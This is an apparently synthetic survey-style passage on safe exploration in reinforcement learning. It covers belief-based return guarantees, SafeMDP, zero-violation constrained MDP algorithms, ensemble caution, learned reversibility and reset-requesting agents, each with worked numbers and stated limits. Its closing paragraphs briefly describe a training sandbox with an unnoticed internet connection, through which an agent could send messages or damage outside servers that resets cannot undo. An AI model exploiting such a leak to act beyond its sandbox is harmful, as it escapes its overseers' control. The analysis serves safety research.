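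Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that is easier to compute. The agent plans in the average MDP, but each action away from home incurs a penalty for uncertainty about where it leads:

σ(*s*, *a*) = Σ E[min(0, *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) − *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*))],

where *P* is the unknown transition probability, *p* is its average under the belief, and the sum runs over all next states *s*′. For the door, the penalty is −1/2 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this estimate never exceeds the true chance under the belief. It can be too pessimistic, and the agent may then reject routes that are safe enough.

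They tested the method on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
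|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98% chance of return in the average MDP did just as badly. In this environment, caution improved exploration, although a 100% chance of return was impossible.

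The guarantee here depends on the agent's belief instead of on reachability, so it is only as good as the prior. At safety level 0.98, an agent that is wrongly 99% sure an action is safe may take it and enter a trap. The risk can also accumulate, because the agent replans after every step with its current state as the new home, and the guarantee covers each plan separately. If the first step of every plan carried the full 2% risk that the safety level allows, the agent would be more likely than not to be stuck within 35 steps.

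### Growing a safe set

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the agent starts with a set of states it knows are safe. Every state *s* has a safety value *r*(*s*), and the agent must avoid states where this value is below a threshold *h*. The agent knows where each action leads, but it can measure the safety value only in states it visits, and the measurements are noisy.

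The agent learns about unvisited states from a smoothness assumption: the safety values of two states differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. Let *l*(*s*′) be the lowest plausible safety value of a state *s*′ in the safe set. Another state *s* is then safe if

*l*(*s*′) − *L* × distance between *s* and *s*′ ≥ *h*.

Suppose the threshold is 2, the lowest plausible value at the agent's position is 5, and *L* is 0.5 per metre. Everything within 6 metres is then safe.

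The algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats four steps:

1. It finds all states that pass this test.
2. It removes any state that the agent cannot reach, or from which it cannot return, without leaving the states that passed.
3. Among the remaining states, it looks for those where a favourable measurement would prove that further states are safe, and picks the one with the most uncertain safety value.
4. It sends the agent there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.

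The second step is necessary because a state can be harmless and still have no safe exit. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, identifies the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They believe this was the first proof of full exploration in MDPs with a safety constraint. Their smoothness condition resembles the local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume, but Turchetta's agent measures safety instead of asking a mentor.

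In a simulated test, SafeMDP guided a rover across a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater in one corner. Over 525 iterations, it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early on. Another ignored the safety threshold, crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. A third, which did not look for measurements that could extend the safe set, explored safely but covered only a small part of the area.

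This experiment did not use the settings the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β, the parameter that controls the width of the confidence intervals, at 2 to show that a less cautious setting can be safe in practice. For a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's formula gives intervals hundreds of times wider by the last iteration. The researchers also had to tune the model of the terrain to make exploration safe and effective.

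This approach replaces the assumption of reachability with assumptions of a known starting set, known transitions and smoothness. If *L* is really 1 per metre in the numerical example, a state 5 metres away could have a safety value of 0, although the agent considers it safe. A narrow crack in flat ground violates the smoothness assumption in the same way. Smoothness also doesn't help the agent judge an action unlike anything it has measured. In "Heaven or Hell", an agent that knows only that *a* is safe never takes *b*, even if *b* leads to heaven. The theorem does not count this lost reward, because it guarantees only that the agent will explore what it can reach safely.

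### Constraints and a known safe policy

In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward. A policy is allowed if its expected total cost in an episode is at most a limit τ. If a crash has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, τ is the highest expected number of crashes per episode that the designer tolerates. Regret compares the agent with the best allowed policy, and a separate quantity, the violation, adds up how far the agent's policies exceed the limit.

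A guarantee of sublinear constraint violation is much weaker than a guarantee of zero violation. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that several earlier algorithms achieved regret and violation of order √*K* over *K* episodes. Over a million episodes, this allows about 1,000 crashes beyond the limit. Under a zero-violation guarantee, the agent's policy stays within the limit in every episode with high probability.

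The definition of violation also matters. Suppose the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode, and an agent alternates between a policy with 0.2 expected crashes and one with none. Its average is exactly at the limit, so definitions that let safer episodes offset the excess give a violation of zero. Without that offset, the violation is 50 after 1,000 episodes. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, argue against allowing the offset because avoiding one crash does not repair an earlier one.

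To achieve zero violation, Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows a policy whose cost *c*₀ is below the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about costs:

1. The agent follows the known policy until it has enough data to show, even with pessimistic cost estimates, that this policy is well within the limit.
2. It then considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.
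3. Among these, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward, and updates its estimates after each episode.

The leading term of the regret is of order *H*³√(*S*³*AK*)/(τ − *c*₀), where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps per episode and τ − *c*₀ the safety margin of the known policy. If the margin is small, the agent may have to follow that policy for a very long time. With 20 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the upper bound on the length of the first phase, ignoring constants and logarithms, is 320 million episodes for a margin of 1 and 32 billion for a margin of 0.1.

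Stradi and colleagues allow the losses that the agent is trying to minimise to change arbitrarily between episodes. Their algorithm S-OPS chooses at random between the known policy and a new one. If the pessimistic cost estimate *w* of the new policy is above the limit, S-OPS follows the known policy with probability

λ = (*w* − τ)/(*w* − *c*₀).

The expected cost is then at most λ*c*₀ + (1 − λ)*w* = τ. Suppose the limit is 0.01 crashes per episode, the known policy has a crash rate of 0.001, and the new policy might crash every time. S-OPS tries the new policy in about 0.9% of episodes. If the new policy does crash every time, the agent crashes once in 100 episodes on average. This is within the limit, so an agent can have zero violation and still crash.

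A designer cannot set the limit to zero, because no policy would then have a positive margin. A very low limit preserves the safety guarantee but can make the regret bound too large to ensure that the agent learns anything useful. For example, to keep the expected number of crashes in a million episodes below 0.01, the limit would have to be one in 100 million per episode. No policy could have a larger margin than that, so a regret bound of order √*K*/margin would be at least 100 billion. With ten steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent cannot lose more than ten million.

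Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, even in bandits, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every round without some knowledge of a safe policy. An agent with no information about costs may choose a policy that exceeds the limit in its first episode.

If a safe policy exists but the agent does not know one, it can still keep its total violation below a constant, however long it runs. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, which is given only the cost of some safe policy, tightens the cost limit at first and relaxes it as the agent learns. The violations happen in the early episodes, but the bound allows this early phase to last about as long as the first phase of OptPess-LP. The bound also lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, does not allow this. It first searches for a safe policy,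 during which it may break the limit, and then uses that policy in S-OPS.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives the most recent result, which reduces the penalty for a poor starting policy. Let *d* be the starting policy's margin and ρ the largest margin of any policy. The paper's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, staying within the limit throughout, which takes about 1/(*d*ρ) episodes. It then uses that policy as the fallback in S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same order for every safe algorithm.

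The table compares the bounds for a million episodes with *d* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring logarithms, constants and the size of the environment. SV-OPS, a simpler algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, requires only that some allowed policy exists.

| Algorithm | Does the agent know a safe policy? | Order of regret | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS (2024) | No | √*K* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
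| CV-OPS (2024) | No | √*K*/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 4,000 | 16 |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | Yes | √*K*/*d* + 1/*d*² | 110,000 | 0 |
| S-OPS (2026 analysis) | Yes | √*K*/*d* | 100,000 | 0 |
| MA-OPS (2026) | Yes | √*K*/ρ + 1/(*d*ρ) | 2,200 | 0 |

A known safe policy replaces only part of the reachability assumption, because all five algorithms also restart after every episode, which is impossible if a crash destroys the car. An earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, achieves zero violation without restarts, but Liu and colleagues point out that it requires the transition probabilities in advance.

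The safe policy may also be less safe than the designer believes. Stradi and colleagues note that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. But doing nothing is dangerous for a car on a motorway or a robot in the middle of an operation. If the safe policy's true cost is higher than assumed, a mixture of it and other policies can exceed the cost limit from the first episode.

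### Caution from uncertainty

The methods so far depend on someone telling the agent what is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can discover cautious behaviour for itself. They train it in familiar situations, then observe it in new ones, where it gets no rewards to learn from.

Their agent trains many neural networks, each with different initial settings, to predict rewards from the same data. The networks' predictions match in familiar situations but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones. To choose a policy, the agent repeatedly draws *N* networks at random and adjusts the policy to raise the average of the *k* lowest predictions. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, it uses only the lowest of 20 predictions, and with *k* = *N*, it uses the average of all *N*.

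In the first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. An eleventh action always gives 0.25, so it is the sensible choice when the agent cannot classify the image. After training on digits only, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. An agent that acts on the average prediction rarely takes the eleventh action. The table shows how often the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, takes it.

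| Images | One policy for all new images | Separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | At most 6% | 68% |

The percentages are higher in the last column because the agent can look for the least favourable predictions for each image. The letters for which it did not take the eleventh action were usually ones that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". On familiar digits, the cautious agent took the eleventh action less than 2% of the time, and all versions of the agent were at least 96.9% accurate.

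In another task, no single action is always safe. Answering 0 earns 1 if correct and loses about 0.2 if wrong, while answering 9 earns 10 if correct and loses about 1.2 if wrong. On clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower numbers, which lose less when wrong.

Caution also requires enough training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits, preparing for worse predictions did not make the agent more cautious. It had not seen enough examples to learn that the eleventh action reliably gave a small reward.

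The final task is a simple driving simulation. During training, obstacles appear only beside the road, and the agents learn that hitting them lowers their reward. When obstacles later appear on the road, the cautious agents drive more slowly and hit fewer of them, at lower speeds. The other agents drive at almost full speed, as they did in training. Some of a cautious agent's networks have generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and this is enough to influence its policy.

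Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that their method converges, with high probability, to a policy that is nearly optimal for the chosen level of caution. The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and is uncertain only about rewards. In the running example, the theorem applies only if the agent already knows that *b* leads permanently to state 2, though it need not know the reward there. The proof also does not show that the resulting policy is safe in the real environment.

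Instead of assuming reachability, the method assumes that enough of the networks predict danger where it exists. If 10% of them do, a draw of 20 contains at least one such network 88% of the time. If only 1% do, the figure is 18%, and if all the networks make the same mistake, the agent gets no warning. The method also does not protect the agent during training. In the driving task, the agent has to see the results of collisions beside the road before it can learn to avoid them elsewhere.

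### Estimating reversibility and undoing steps

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, let the agent estimate from experience whether it can take back an action. After action *a* in state *s*, the agent checks whether it returns to *s* within *K* steps. It records *y* = 1 if it does and *y* = 0 if not, and updates its estimate:

Φ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)Φ(*s*, *a*) + α*y*,

where α is a small learning rate. The agent then subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward for the action, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the algorithm also performs a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state.

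In CliffWalking, a standard test in which the agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In a taxi simulation, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9% and improved total reward by 65.7%. When Sorstkins and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that rollback accounted for most of the improvement.

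These tests do not involve real traps. In the standard version of CliffWalking, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start. In the taxi simulation, an agent that attempts an illegal pick-up loses points, but the state does not change. The results show that the agent avoids heavily penalized mistakes, but not that it could avoid unrecoverable ones.

Sorstkins and colleagues state that Φ converges to the probability of returning within *K* steps if the agent tries the action often enough and conditions do not change. This does not guarantee safety, because an agent cannot repeat an action that destroys it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 1, Φ falls below 1/2 only after seven failures. A low initial estimate would make the agent more careful, but that caution would come from the designer.

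Rollback also appears to distort the estimate. Suppose the agent takes *b* in the running example and the algorithm puts it back in state 1. If the agent then takes *a*, it observes state 1 within the time limit, and the published pseudocode records *b* as reversible, even though the agent returned only because of the rollback.

The method therefore replaces reachability with the ability to restore an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator and in some software. Sorstkins and colleagues suggest applications such as autonomous driving and surgery, where predicting irreversibility might be useful but rollback would often be impossible, for example after a collision.

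### Resets and their limits

A reset returns the environment to its starting state. This limits the loss from a trap to the current episode, so the usual regret proofs work again. But somebody has to perform the resets, and standard methods require one every few hundred steps.

*When to Ask for Help* presents PAINT, a method that reduces this work by having the agent learn to recognise when it is stuck and request a reset only then. The paper's performance measure resembles regret, but adds up the shortfall of the agent's policy after each reset instead of after each step. An agent does well on this measure if it needs few resets to learn a good policy.

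PAINT needs a person to label some states as reversible or irreversible. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible until the next reset. The person can therefore find the point of no return by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains that point, and so on. For a run of 50,000 steps, this takes about 16 checks. The agent uses these labels to train a classifier that estimates whether a state is reversible.

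The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states, because PAINT replaces the reward there with a value below the lowest possible reward. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a replacement value of −0.1 and γ = 0.99, entering an irreversible state is worth −10, while the worst reversible outcome is worth 0. The penalty applies to all irreversible states, including good ones, so PAINT assumes that the best policy never leaves the part of the environment connected to the starting state.

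A theorem in the paper bounds how much the agent can lose through errors in the classifier. If its estimate is off by at most δ in every state, the loss in discounted value is at most

2δ(*R*max − *R*min + ε)/(1 − γ)²,

where *R*max and *R*min are the highest and lowest rewards and ε is the gap between the lowest reward and the replacement. In the example, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 220, although no policy can earn more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most one unit, the error would have to be below 0.00005 in every state.

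In simulated object-manipulation tasks, PAINT needed about 100 resets in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. Resetting every 300 steps would have required 10,000. The paper acknowledges that the agent will still enter irreversible states while exploring. Because the method reduces human work but does not prevent damage, it is suitable only if each error is easy enough to repair, as when an object falls off the table without breaking.

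A reset also restores only what the designer treats as part of the environment. Suppose an agent trains inside a simulated computer that has an unnoticed connection to the internet. Resetting the simulation undoes the agent's changes to files there, but it does not recall a message the agent has sent or repair damage to an outside server. That server is part of the true state of the environment, so the reset does not return the agent to where it started.

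The theorems for episodic learning assume that every reset is complete, so they would not apply if there were such a leak. If the reward depends only on what happens inside the simulation, the leak would not show up in the agent's regret during training.
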